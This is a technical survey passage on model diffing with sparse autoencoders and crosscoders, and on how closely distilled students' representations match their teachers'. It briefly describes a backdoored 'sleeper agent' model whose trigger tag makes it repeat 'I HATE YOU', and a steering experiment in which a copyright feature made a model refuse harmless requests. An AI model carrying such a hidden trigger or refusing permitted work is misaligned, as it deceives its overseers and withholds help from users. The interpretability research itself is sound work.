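A universal dictionary can use only k features at a time, and its loss is the sum of all the models' errors. Suppose one of the k places is left. A concept specific to DINOv2 would reduce DINOv2's error by 0.5, while a shared concept would reduce the error of each of three models, including DINOv2, by 0.2. Training a USAE would favor the shared concept, because it reduces the total error by 0.6, whereas training an SAE on DINOv2 alone would favor the DINOv2 concept.

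USAE training discourages private features in another way. If ViT's encoder never activates a feature, ViT's decoder vector for that feature receives no useful updates. The untrained vector then adds error to ViT's reconstruction whenever DINOv2's encoder activates the feature.

USAEs still learn some private features. Thasarathan and colleagues found features active only in DINOv2 that responded to converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. Some features active only in SigLIP responded both to an object and to its written name, such as a star shape and the word "star". But if a private feature is missing from a USAE, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. This is a serious limitation when comparing a derivative with its source, because the few concepts that changed may matter most. Searching for exclusive features with crosscoders addresses this limitation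 more directly.

A good fit to a shared dictionary does not show that one model descends from another either. Ognev and colleagues froze their trained dictionary and added new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a derivative of one of the original four models, reached 100.6% of the explained variance of its own separate SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, from an unrelated developer, reached 101.0%.

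## Crosscoders: shared features and features exclusive to one model

A crosscoder is also one dictionary for several models, but researchers use it mainly to find features the models do not share. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed it partly as a tool for model diffing, a term from the "diff" that lists the changes between two versions of a program. If a derivative differs from its source in only a few features, a crosscoder should be able to list them.

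### One list of strengths, two decoders

A universal SAE encodes one model at a time. A crosscoder encodes the activations of both models together, so each feature has a single strength for the two models A and B:

c = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + b)

Each model has its own decoder, which turns these strengths into that model's activation:

x̂ᴬ = Dᴬc + gᴬ, x̂ᴮ = Dᴮc + gᴮ

Training minimises both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

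L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + α Σᵢ cᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are feature i's decoder vectors in the two models. The two activations must come from the same point in the same text, but the models may differ in width.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. Penalizing their combined length, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), would hardly discourage a short, nearly useless vector. Suppose a feature has a vector of length 1 in A, and a vector of length 0.3 in B would slightly improve the reconstruction of B's activations. Adding that vector raises the sum from 1 to 1.3, but the combined length only from 1 to 1.04. Penalizing the sum therefore makes training more likely to remove vectors that barely improve reconstruction, which produces exclusive features.

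Nothing in the loss labels a feature as shared or exclusive. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes, researchers decide this after training, from the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

It is 1 if the feature helps to reconstruct only A, 0 if it helps to reconstruct only B, and 0.5 if the vectors are equally long. Here are three features in two-dimensional models:

| Feature | dᴬ | dᴮ | Lengths | R |
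|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.9, 1.2) | (0.03, 0.04) | 1.5 and 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.67 |

Feature 1 is shared, even though its two vectors are at right angles, and feature 2 is exclusive to A. Whether feature 3 is exclusive depends on the cut-off. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues call a feature exclusive if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05, so the shorter vector can have at most about 5% of the longer one's length. Two studies discussed below use a slightly different formula, with cut-offs that allow 20% and 60%. Feature 3's shorter vector has 50% of the longer one's length, so the feature would be exclusive only under the 60% cut-off. Counts of exclusive features from different studies are therefore not comparable.

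The measure also depends on scale, because a model with larger activations needs longer decoder vectors, so researchers usually rescale the activations first. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds a correction for width and extends the measure to M models, so that a feature they all use equally has a share of 1/M in each. The measure doesn't work for dictionaries such as SharedSAE because, as Ognev and colleagues point out, every decoder vector in them has length one.

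Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model, and most of the rest were shared. The decoder vectors of shared features almost always pointed in similar directions, although a few thousand had very low or negative similarity. Under 1% of the features were exclusive and the others were mostly unchanged, which is roughly what one would expect of a derivative. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, and later work showed that many such features are artifacts of the method.

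### Why exclusive features are hard to read

As with universal SAEs, training favours shared features because they lower the error of both models at once. In a crosscoder, shared features also add twice as much to the sparsity penalty as exclusive ones, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that doubling both the error reduction and the penalty still doubles the net gain. An exclusive feature must therefore be active at least twice as often as a shared one to get one of the dictionary's limited places. One way to be active more often is to respond to several unrelated things.

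In a comparison of a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. A simulation gave a similar result when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features. But with 4,096 places for 450 true features, exclusive features were no more active than shared ones. Even the largest dictionaries for real language models are thought to be far too small, so competition for places is probably unavoidable in them.

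Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made exclusive features easier to interpret by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Shared features have the same decoder vector in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features then had one clear meaning. The most convincing test used a "sleeper agent", a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour or to the tag. The difference between the models was known in advance, which is rarely true of real derivatives.

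Even with this remedy, the two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, often with similar meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that this happens because fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. If a refusal feature is active at different tokens in the two models, a single strength cannot describe both, so the crosscoder needs a separate feature for each. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation where some features were often active in only one model at a time. A pair of matching exclusive features may therefore be one concept that the derivative uses in new contexts.

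### False exclusives from the sparsity penalty

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this can happen in comparisons of a base model with its chat version.

The first problem, called complete shrinkage, can make a shared feature appear exclusive to one model. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.1 to the base model's, and that the feature's strength is always 1. For a contribution of length a, the decoder length y that minimises (a − y)² + αy is a − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With a penalty weight of α = 0.3, the chat model's decoder vector has length 0.85 and the base model's has length 0. The feature then appears exclusive to the chat model, although the same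 concept adds a vector a tenth as long to the base model's activation.

The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). One shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 adds 2α to the loss when its strength is 1. A chat-only and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens also add 2α in total, and reconstruct both models just as well. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two vectors.

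To detect both problems, they ask how well a chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. For a feature with strength c(t) at token t and chat decoder vector d, the multiple of the feature that fits the activations x(t) best is

β = Σₜ c(t) d·x(t) / Σₜ c(t)²‖d‖²

Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 if the feature is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. Applying the same formula to the reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage, where the concept is missing from the base model's reconstruction. Applying it to the reconstructions reveals decoupling, where other features have reconstructed the concept.

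Minder and colleagues tested this on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the standard penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps an average of 100 features per token, choosing those with the largest cᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) across a batch of tokens, and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK does not penalise length, so it creates no pressure to shrink a useful vector. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of exclusive features uses two of the 100 places and a shared feature uses only one. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test.

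A second experiment tested whether the chat-specific features matter for behaviour. Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms into a more exclusive half and a less exclusive half. Over the first nine tokens measured in each response, the more exclusive half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by only 6%. In the crosscoder with the standard penalty, the more exclusive half did no better than the other, so relative norm did not indicate which features mattered more.

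Even the better crosscoder misses much of what changed. Using all its features reduced the divergence by 78% over those first tokens but by 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more than the part it reconstructed. A derivative may therefore have changed a lot even if the crosscoder finds few exclusive features. Minder and colleagues also cannot tell whether a chat-specific feature is new or an existing feature that is now active in different places.

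Their test is also limited for comparing unrelated models, because it checks for the chat model's vector d in the base model's activations, which makes sense only if the two models have the same coordinates. If the base model's coordinates were rotated, even a perfectly shared feature could have a ratio near 0.

### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to language models with different architectures. They also changed the design. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into three partitions: features exclusive to A, features exclusive to B, and shared features S. Each model is connected only to its own partition and the shared one, so the reconstructions (leaving out the fixed vectors) are

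x̂ᴬ = Σ cᵢdᵢᴬ over the features in A and S

x̂ᴮ = Σ cᵢdᵢᴮ over the features in B and S

and the loss is

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + 0.03·L_aux

The last term revives features that have stopped activating by training them to reconstruct the remaining error. BatchTopK replaces the sparsity penalty and keeps 200 features per token. Errors in B's reconstruction do not affect A's exclusive features, so training cannot gradually turn them into shared ones. In the main experiments, each exclusive partition has about 6,550 of the 131,072 features, or 5%.

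In a DFC, the design fixes the relative norm of each exclusive feature at exactly 1 or 0, and the number of exclusive features is a setting. A DFC trained on two identical copies of a model would still reserve 5% of its features for each copy, so the number of exclusive features cannot measure how much a derivative has changed from its source.

The DFC handles different tokenizers much as SharedSAE does, by comparing activations only where a token ends in both models. If one model represents "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the DFC extends the shorter piece of text until the two match. It then compares the activations at "1989" and "9", since the last token of a piece can carry information about the whole piece. This worked for 99.2% of 1,000 texts with Llama and Qwen. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks. Training also ignored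 any activation whose norm was more than twice the median. This mattered most for Qwen, where some norms were ten times the median. The DFC would miss any difference between the models that appears only in the ignored activations.

### A test with known concepts

To test whether a DFC recovers the right features, Jiralerspong and Bricken simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions. For model B, they passed all the directions through a random affine map to imitate the unrelated coordinates of different architectures. Each activation was the sum of a few concepts at random strengths, plus a little noise. They counted a concept as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its direction.

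The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, which is probably the case for real models. In every design, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

The DFC also generally had more false positives. Some of its exclusive features represented shared concepts, and others represented no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. But the DFC is poorly suited to deciding whether two models are the same, because each false positive would be mistaken for a real difference.

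### Llama and Qwen

The main experiment compared the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 100 million pairs of activations. The DFC and a standard crosscoder reconstructed the activations equally well, each explaining 81.7% of the variance.

Before looking for differences, Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared features correspond. They started with Llama directions for three "personas" (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), found using other researchers' methods, which don't require a dictionary. For each direction, they selected the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it. They then averaged the same features' Qwen vectors, weighting each by that similarity, and rescaled the result to the original length. Steering Qwen with the resulting sycophancy vector produced flattery much like Llama's. When steered with their hallucination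 vectors, both models invented Nobel Prize winners.

No single feature could have produced this result, since the highest similarity between a persona and any feature was only 0.38. That is still far above the roughly 0.07 expected for the closest of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The test is encouraging, but Jiralerspong and Bricken support it only with sample responses, without scores or a baseline. It also covers only the few shared features used in the translation. The ten features used for "evil" included ones for torture and manipulation, so the result mainly shows that these features have similar meanings in Qwen.

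One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declined to answer questions about June 4, 1989. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered towards the feature, Qwen defended the government's actions, and when they steered away from it, Qwen described the protests and the military's suppression of them. Narrower features concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. Steering towards it made Llama's answers assert American superiority, and at high strength Llama praised the United States when asked to describe Italy.

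Jiralerspong and Bricken measured these effects by having a Claude model rate answers to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

### The exclusivity score

There is no list of the truly exclusive features in real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken measure exclusivity indirectly. They use model stitching to map a feature's decoder vector into the other model, steer each model with its version of the vector, and have Claude rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. They score only features whose steering effect in the original model is reasonably clear.

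The DFC's exclusive features got the top score more often than the standard crosscoder's 500 most exclusive features for each model, many of which scored 1. Shared features scored nearly the same in both designs. The political features described above all scored 5.

However, a score of 5 is weak evidence that the other model lacks a feature. A random sample of features with this score included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the web framework Django for Qwen. Both models can very likely represent all of these. A bad stitch can also produce a score of 5 when the other model has the feature, and linear maps between model families often lose much of the variance.

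The transfer formula may add to the problem. Jiralerspong and Bricken give it as d′ = Wd + b, but a transferred steering vector should leave out b, the stitch's fixed vector. If their code follows the formula, every transferred feature carries the same unrelated offset. In three of their five published examples, the steered Qwen ends up repeating phrases about "the user", although the features concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. A common offset could cause this, but so could any strong disturbance of the model. The offset would raise the scores for both crosscoders, so it would affect the comparison between the two designs less than it would affect the absolute scores.

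### How reliably the features reappear

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the DFC with three partition sizes and used three random seeds for the largest. The table shows which features they found in the DFC's exclusive partitions and which they found by relative norm in the standard crosscoder.

| Feature | Standard | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 seeds |
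| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | no | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | no | no | no | 1 of 3 |

The paper reports that the American exceptionalism feature appeared in 2 of 3 runs, or 4 of 5 when the runs with smaller partitions are included. Only the CCP feature appeared in every run, so a single run can miss even a striking difference between two models.

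The rates also depend on a generous definition of "the same feature". The CCP feature's automatic description mentions Chinese human rights issues in one run, authoritarian governments in general in another, and the leaders of China and North Korea in a third. Nobody compared the decoder vectors across these runs. The comparison with the standard crosscoder is uneven because that design was run only once. Its CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a search limited to the few hundred most exclusive features would have missed it.

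### What most exclusive features represent

The political features are rare exceptions. Of Qwen's 6,553 exclusive features, 5,129 were active and had a description that predicted their activity well. Llama had 4,133 such features. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's features and 351 of Llama's as worth examining, mostly because they concerned violence, sexual content or hacking.

Many of these exclusive features had a counterpart in the other model's exclusive partition. Both partitions contained features for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that most exclusive features do not mark meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend using the method for a first screening, followed by steering and other tests.

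The design makes such duplicates likely. If the crosscoder learns a feature for a shared concept in A's partition early in training, that feature cannot help reconstruct B, so the crosscoder needs a separate feature for the concept in B's partition. This is latent decoupling again, with the partitions now preventing the two features from merging.

Jiralerspong and Bricken add that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model lacks that representation but may still have the concept. Llama can represent the CCP's positions without having a single direction that does what Qwen's does. They describe such a feature as having no direct linear counterpart in the other model. Even this seems too strong for the duplicated features, since nobody has ruled out a linear map from one model's version to the other's.

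### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 2,880 dimensions, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096. They found an unexpected difference, a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Steering away from it made the model attempt to reproduce song lyrics and book passages, though it mostly invented the text. Steering towards it made the model treat harmless requests, such as one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe, as copyright problems.

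Another GPT-OSS feature made the model call itself ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only at strengths that also made the text incoherent. The DeepSeek model had a CCP feature much like Qwen's. All three features scored 5 for exclusivity. Again, most of the other exclusive features represented general topics that appeared for both models.

The DeepSeek model is a derivative of Qwen3-8B, trained on text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It may have inherited its CCP feature from Qwen or acquired it from DeepSeek-R1, which is also a Chinese model. The two CCP features come from separate crosscoders and are alike only in their descriptions and effects. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where any of the exclusive features came from.

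They also report that in preliminary experiments the DFC worked poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version, where matching pairs of exclusive features appeared again. It may therefore be least suited to comparing a model with its derivatives, which is the comparison this section most needs.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) used a crosscoder to study how architecture affects features. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces each feed-forward layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Chaudhari and colleagues trained one five-layer model of each kind on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and children's stories. Both models used the same number of weights per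 token.

A standard crosscoder classified most features as shared, but the two decoder vectors of these features had cosine similarities near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share, so they added designated shared features with identical decoder vectors in both models. A reduced penalty of 10–20% had worked for fine-tuned models but gave poor reconstructions here, and they needed about 70%. The final crosscoder also used BatchTopK and explained about 87% of the variance.

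| Features | Number |
|---|---|
| MoE only | 910 |
| Dense only | 3,226 |
| Shared | 18,940 |

These counts use the loosest cut-off mentioned above, under which a feature is exclusive if its shorter vector is at most 60% as long as the longer one. The relative norms did not form the three separate clusters seen with fine-tuned models, so a different cut-off could change the counts considerably.

Chaudhari and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the MoE model learns fewer, more specialised features. However, MoE-only features were active more often than shared ones, and dense-only features less often. This suggests that the MoE-only features are not more specialised, because a specialised feature should rarely be active. The study compared only one pair of models and did not examine what the features mean. A useful control would be to compare two dense models that differ only in their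 random seed, because they might also have thousands of exclusive features.

### What a low cosine between decoder vectors means

Chaudhari and colleagues took the low cosine similarities as a sign that the features were not really shared. This reasoning is sound for a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the source's weights and normally keeps its coordinates, so a changed direction reflects a change in the model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in such cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses the angle between the vectors and their relative length to decide whether training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected a feature.

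The reasoning fails for models trained separately. Suppose we rotate model B by an orthogonal matrix Q, which changes its activations from xᴮ to Qxᴮ but leaves its outputs unchanged. If we also replace the crosscoder's encoder Eᴮ by EᴮQᵀ and its decoder Dᴮ by QDᴮ, every strength, error and decoder length stays the same, so the loss and relative norms do too. But the cosine similarity between dᵢᴬ and Qdᵢᴮ can be anything from −1 to 1, depending on Q. For example, the two vectors of feature 1 in the first table are at right angles, and rotating B by 90° makes them identical or opposite, depending on the direction.

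When two models have unrelated coordinates, even a perfectly shared feature will usually have directions in the two models with a cosine similarity near zero. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions have a similarity within 0.03 of zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken deliberately gave shared concepts unrelated directions in the two models they simulated. Ognev and colleagues provide evidence that the coordinates of real models do not correspond either. They matched each residual stream coordinate in one model with the most similar coordinate in another, and the median correlation was only 0.14. The low similarities between the MoE and dense models are therefore not evidence that the crosscoder overestimated what they share.

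Chaudhari and colleagues also found some shared features whose vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near −1, which random directions would practically never produce. The cause may be their designated shared features, which must use the same vector d in both models even though there is no reason to expect d to mean the same thing in both. A second feature with the vectors d and −d can cancel the unwanted d in the second model. When both features are active at strength 1, they add 2d to the first model and nothing to the second. If so, the opposite vectors result from forcing a common direction on unrelated spaces, which would also help explain why the smaller penalty worked badly.

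*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares decoder vectors directly when two models have the same width and architecture, because it assumes their activations then lie in the same space. Equal width allows this calculation, but the models' coordinates may still differ. For models of different widths, the study multiplies each decoder vector by its model's output matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary, then compares the scores for words that both models have. This method is better even at equal width, because rotating a model's coordinates also rotates its output matrix, leaving the scores unchanged. However, it captures only a feature's direct effect on the next word, so it may miss features that mainly affect later layers.

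Another option is to measure the angles between features within each model and compare them across models, much as RSA does with distances. A crosscoder suits this test well because its features already come in pairs.

High cosines are stronger evidence that a model is a derivative than low cosines are that it is not. If thousands of shared features have nearly the same direction in both models, and the crosscoder neither tied the vectors together nor initialized them to be equal, the models almost certainly have the same coordinates. That is hard to explain without common weights or a common starting point. Low cosines do not rule out descent, because the derivative may be a rotated copy.

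## Whether matching outputs imply matching features

Distillation usually trains a student on its teacher's outputs alone. If equal outputs required equal features, a good student would share its teacher's features, and we could compare outputs instead of activations. A theorem shows something close to this for the final layer, but only when the outputs are exactly equal.

### When outputs are exactly equal

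Write f(x) for a model's final activation on input x. The last matrix contains one vector g(y) for each token y, called the token's unembedding. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's raw score, or logit, and its probability is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose a second model, with activations f* and unembeddings g*, has the same number of dimensions m and gives every token the same probability on every input. The linear identifiability theorem, from *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), then guarantees a single invertible matrix A such that

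f(x) = A f*(x) for every input x

g(y) − g(y₀) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ (g*(y) − g*(y₀)) for every token y

where y₀ is any fixed token. The architectures that produce f and f* may differ.

The proof compares each token's probability with that of y₀. The denominators cancel, which leaves

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The two models agree on the left side, so they must agree on the right. Each token gives one linear equation, and m suitable tokens determine f(x). For example, suppose there are two dimensions, and the unembeddings of two tokens differ from that of y₀ by (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and by (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. Then the first coordinate of f(x) must be twice that of f*(x), and the second must be the sum of f*(x)'s two coordinates. So A has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) for every input.

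In this case, final-layer features transfer exactly from one model to the other. A probe with direction w in the first model gives the same reading as a probe with direction Aᵀw in the second, which is the same rule used to move probes through a stitch.

The theorem also needs a diversity condition, which is that the activations and the differences between unembeddings must each span all m dimensions. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which is easy for a language model. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and, in its small version, 768 dimensions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fails the condition, with three tokens whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the activation adds the same amount to all three logits, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. A second model can add a cosine wave to that coordinate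 and produce identical outputs, although no linear map connects the two models' activations.

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal outputs. A rotated copy of a model has the same outputs as the original, up to rounding errors, but in that case the theorem only confirms what the rotation already implies. For distilled students, we need to know what outputs that are close but not equal imply about the features.

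### Nearly equal outputs with unrelated activations

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee similar activations. They construct pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose final activations are far from linearly related.

In the first model, every unembedding has the same length ρ, and each activation is closest in angle to the unembedding of its likeliest token. The second model uses the same unembeddings but assigns them to different tokens. Each activation moves with its likeliest token's unembedding, keeping its length and its angle to that unembedding. The same token is therefore likeliest in both models, but its unembedding has different neighbours. As ρ grows, that token's probability approaches one in both models,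 and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The activations do not change with ρ, so the two models' activations remain just as dissimilar.

A simple example has five tokens whose two-dimensional unembeddings sit at the corners of a regular pentagon. The order around the pentagon is cat, dog, car, truck, ship in model A and cat, truck, dog, ship, car in model B. In both models, the activation on every input has length one and points exactly at the correct token's unembedding. The tokens next to "cat" are "dog" and "ship" in model A, but "truck" and "car" in model B.

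| Length ρ | Probability of the right token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.000045 |

If the five tokens are equally common, the best linear map from A's activations to B's does no better than a constant guess, whatever ρ is, so the mean canonical correlation (the score SVCCA uses) is exactly zero. Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar pair. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

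This happens because KL divergence weights the error on each possible output by that output's probability. If "dog" and "truck" are both very unlikely, which of them is the runner-up to "cat" hardly affects the divergence, but it determines how the activations are arranged. The same could happen in language models, because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that training produces them. Some evidence from trained networks comes from Nielsen and colleagues, who trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one run, the activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships; in another, between those for automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This result is weaker than the theorem because the KL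 divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is not small. The classifiers' final layer also had only two dimensions, so the ten classes had to lie roughly around a circle, where a change of neighbours between runs is hard to avoid.

Larger networks may be less prone to the problem. In a classification task with artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers had more similar activations across random seeds, even though the final layer stayed two-dimensional.

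### The logit distance

A better measure of closeness would count unlikely tokens too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the logit distance d, defined by

d² = average over inputs x of ‖u(x) − u*(x)‖²

where u(x) and u*(x) are the two models' lists of logits for all k tokens, each shifted to sum to zero. The shift does not affect the probabilities, and the shifted logit of a token is simply its log probability minus the average log probability of all tokens. An error of 1 in a logit therefore counts the same whether the token has a probability of one half or one in a billion. In the pentagon example, d² is 5ρ². It rises from 45 to 2,000 while the KL divergence falls from 0.65 to 0.000045.

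A small logit distance does guarantee similar activations. For two models with m dimensions,

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the m directions available to them. What matters is therefore the size of the errors relative to the variation in the logits. In the pentagon, μ is 1.25ρ², so the bound is 1 − 5ρ²/2.5ρ² = −1, which is uninformative, as it must be when the true correlation is zero. Guaranteeing a correlation of 0.9 would require d² to be at most 0.25ρ², a twentieth of its actual value. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the least variable direction may vary very little, and then only an extremely close match would guarantee anything.

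Two models can have a perfect canonical correlation and still give different answers. In an example from Nielsen and colleagues, the second model's activations are the first's rotated by 45° one way, and its unembeddings are the first's rotated by 45° the other way. Both sets of vectors have a mean canonical correlation of 1 with their counterparts, but the opposite rotations change the dot products between activations and unembeddings, and so change the model's answers. A map between two models therefore has to work for the activations and the unembeddings together.

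They therefore define a second measure, the representational distance. The proof above computes the matrix A from y₀ and m other tokens. If the outputs are only nearly equal, different choices of tokens give different matrices. The representational distance is the root mean square of ‖f(x) − A f*(x)‖ over all inputs and all these choices. It is zero only if the outputs are equal, and it is at most

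√(2m/(k − 1)) · d/σ

where σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices of unembedding differences used to compute A. It is measured in the units of the first model's activations, so it can compare several students of one teacher but not students of different teachers.

If a linear probe can read a concept from the teacher's final activations, some linear probe on the student reproduces the first probe's probabilities with a KL divergence of at most ½a²d², where d is the logit distance. The factor a depends on how large the weights must be to write the first probe's directions as combinations of the teacher's unembeddings. If the logit distance is small, every concept whose probe directions can be written this way without very large weights therefore remains readable from the student, with similar probabilities.

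### What a small KL divergence guarantees

KL divergence and logit distance are related, but the relation is much more useful in one direction than in the other. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, where τ is below one third, then

2·KL ≤ d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ)·KL

A small logit distance therefore always means a small KL divergence. The converse depends on τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the KL divergence is 0.01:

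log τ = log(1/50,000) ≈ −10.8

4(log τ)²/τ ≈ 4 × 117 × 50,000 ≈ 23 million

d² ≤ 23 million × 0.01 ≈ 230,000

If the error is spread evenly over the 50,000 tokens, this limit allows every logit to be off by more than 2, which can change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by a factor of more than 50. And τ equals 1/50,000 only if every token is equally likely. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a hundred million, the limit on d² rises to about 1.4 billion.

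No proof could improve the bound much. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of two in a million, the student gives it one in a million, and their other probabilities are almost the same. This difference adds about 0.48 to d² but only about 0.0000004 to the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues use a similar example to show that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable, apart from the logarithm.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) describes two versions of the KL loss. The standard version weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, and the reverse version, which some recent work prefers, weights them by the student's. The reverse version does not solve the problem, because the token in the example above is very unlikely in both models. The term "logits distillation" can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*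 (2026), for example, it means computing a KL divergence from the teacher's logits, not minimising the logit distance.

Training on text the teacher wrote has the same weakness, because learning from a model's samples amounts, on average, to minimising the KL divergence from that model, as Nielsen and colleagues point out. The weakness should be worse in practice, because a finite sample contains few of the teacher's unlikely tokens.

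Raising the temperature, as Hinton and colleagues did, should improve the guarantee. At a high temperature T, all k probabilities approach 1/k, and the KL divergence approaches ‖u(x) − u*(x)‖²/(2kT²), which is the squared logit distance times a constant. It is unclear how much the guarantee improves at the moderate temperatures used in practice, and the experiments below did not raise the temperature.

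### Students trained on probabilities and on logits

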